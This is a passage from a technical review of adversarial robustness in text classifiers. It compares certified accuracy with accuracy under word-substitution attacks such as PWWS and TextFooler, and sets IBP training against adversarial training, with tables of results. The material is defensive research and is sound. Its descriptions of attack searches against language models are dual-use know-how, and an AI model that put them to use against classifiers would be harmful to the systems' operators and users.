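Wang and colleagues also multiply Δ by a factor that they approximate with the correct label's vote share. The approximation assumes that showing the model a word the attacker may change doesn't affect how likely it is to predict the correct label. But an attacker will choose the words that most support the correct label, so the approximation probably makes the radius too large, and CluCERT's radii are better treated as estimates than as proofs. In the 20-word example, the factor raises the radius from one to two when the vote share is 85%.

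### Certified accuracy beside accuracy under attack

Certified accuracy is the share of texts that the model classifies correctly and for which a proof shows that no allowed substitution changes the label. The model's worst-case accuracy is at least its certified accuracy and at most its accuracy under attack. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 reviews correctly, an attack fools it on 150 of those, and a proof covers 600. The worst-case accuracy is then between 60% and 75%. For each of the 150 reviews in between, either the attack missed a substitution that changes the label or the bound was too loose to prove that none exists. More queries or a tighter bound can shrink this group, but its size doesn't show which would help more.

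None of the three recent papers reports both certified accuracy and accuracy under attack for the same model. Bouri and Saoud report only accuracy with and without attacks, as does *S-GBT*, while Wang and colleagues certify ChatGPT-3.5 but attack Vicuna. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* does report certified accuracies for its smoothing method, 76.45% on IMDB and 90.58% on Yelp.

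Bouri and Saoud's results for the IBP-trained convolutional network on IMDB give an upper bound on its accuracy under worst-case substitution. PWWS, the genetic algorithm and particle swarm search left its accuracy at 75.9%, 76.0% and 75.9%. This agreement suggests that the attacks missed few successful substitutions, but only a certified accuracy for the same network could confirm this. Subtracting the 76.45% from these figures would be meaningless because it belongs to another model.

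The two sides of a bracket must also assume the same candidate sets. A proof that covers "like" and "favor" doesn't rule out an attack that uses "adore". Bouri and Saoud make this objection to most certified defences, since an attacker doesn't have to use the defender's list of synonyms. Adding more candidates to the proof makes the boxes larger and the bounds looser, and it can force the classifier to ignore real differences in meaning. IBP is also stricter than necessary because it allows every word to change at once, whereas an attacker with an edit limit of 10% has far fewer options.

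### Training on successful attacks

Ideally, a developer would train the classifier on the worst text in each search space. IBP training minimises an upper bound on the loss for that text. Adversarial training uses an attack to find a bad text and minimises the loss on it, which is a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues argue in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* that adversarial training is unlikely to find the worst case because the search space is so complex.

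Jia and colleagues compared IBP training with data augmentation, which adds altered texts to the training data. On IMDB, accuracy under attack was 8% with ordinary training, 35% with augmentation and 75% with IBP. On SNLI, it was 41%, 71% and 75%. Augmentation probably comes so close to IBP on SNLI because the sentences are short and have far fewer possible altered versions.

Adversarial training needs a search that uses few queries because the developer has to keep attacking the classifier as it changes. At TextFooler's average query count for IMDB, one pass over the training reviews would take about 28 million queries.

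Liu and colleagues tested whether a better search also produces better training examples. They attacked an IMDB classifier using WordNet candidates, added the successful texts to its training data, retrained it and attacked it again. (The caption names BERT as the classifier, but the initial success rates match those of a convolutional network elsewhere in the paper.)

| Attack | Success before retraining | After training on PWWS examples | After training on local search examples |
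|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 82.8% | 75.4% | 74.2% |
| Local search | 85.6% | 80.2% | 78.2% |

Retraining on the examples from local search lowered the success rates by 1.3 to 2.0 points more than retraining on those from PWWS. But local search had used about four times as many queries per text on that network, and Liu and colleagues did not compare the two with equal numbers of queries. Given as many queries, PWWS might have produced enough extra examples to make up the difference. Most attacks still succeeded after either kind of retraining.

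Methods that integrate the attack into training do much better. Bouri and Saoud compared two of them on a BiLSTM trained on IMDB. ATFL uses a fast gradient-based attack to create altered texts during training. ASCC trains on the region between a word's vector and those of its synonyms, so it doesn't have to search through individual words.

| Training method | Accuracy without attack | PWWS | Genetic algorithm | Particle swarm |
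|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.2% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| ATFL | 85.1% | 72.2% | 75.5% | 74.0% |
| ASCC | 84.3% | 74.2% | 76.8% | 75.5% |
| IBP | 77.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% | 67.6% |
| Growth Bound Matrix | 89.6% | 76.8% | 77.8% | 84.3% |

Both methods beat IBP here, but IBP beat both on the convolutional network. Neither of the two methods provides a proof, so a stronger search could still lower their figures.

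BERT seems harder to protect in this way. Its accuracy under TextFooler was 10.3% with ordinary training and between 19.0% and 45.3% with the adversarial training methods in the same paper. The Growth Bound Matrix reached 90.6%, but in the design Bouri and Saoud describe, BERT only supplies word vectors and its parameters stay fixed, so the penalty acts only on the smaller network that reads those vectors. They did not test that design without the penalty, so some of the improvement may come from keeping BERT fixed.
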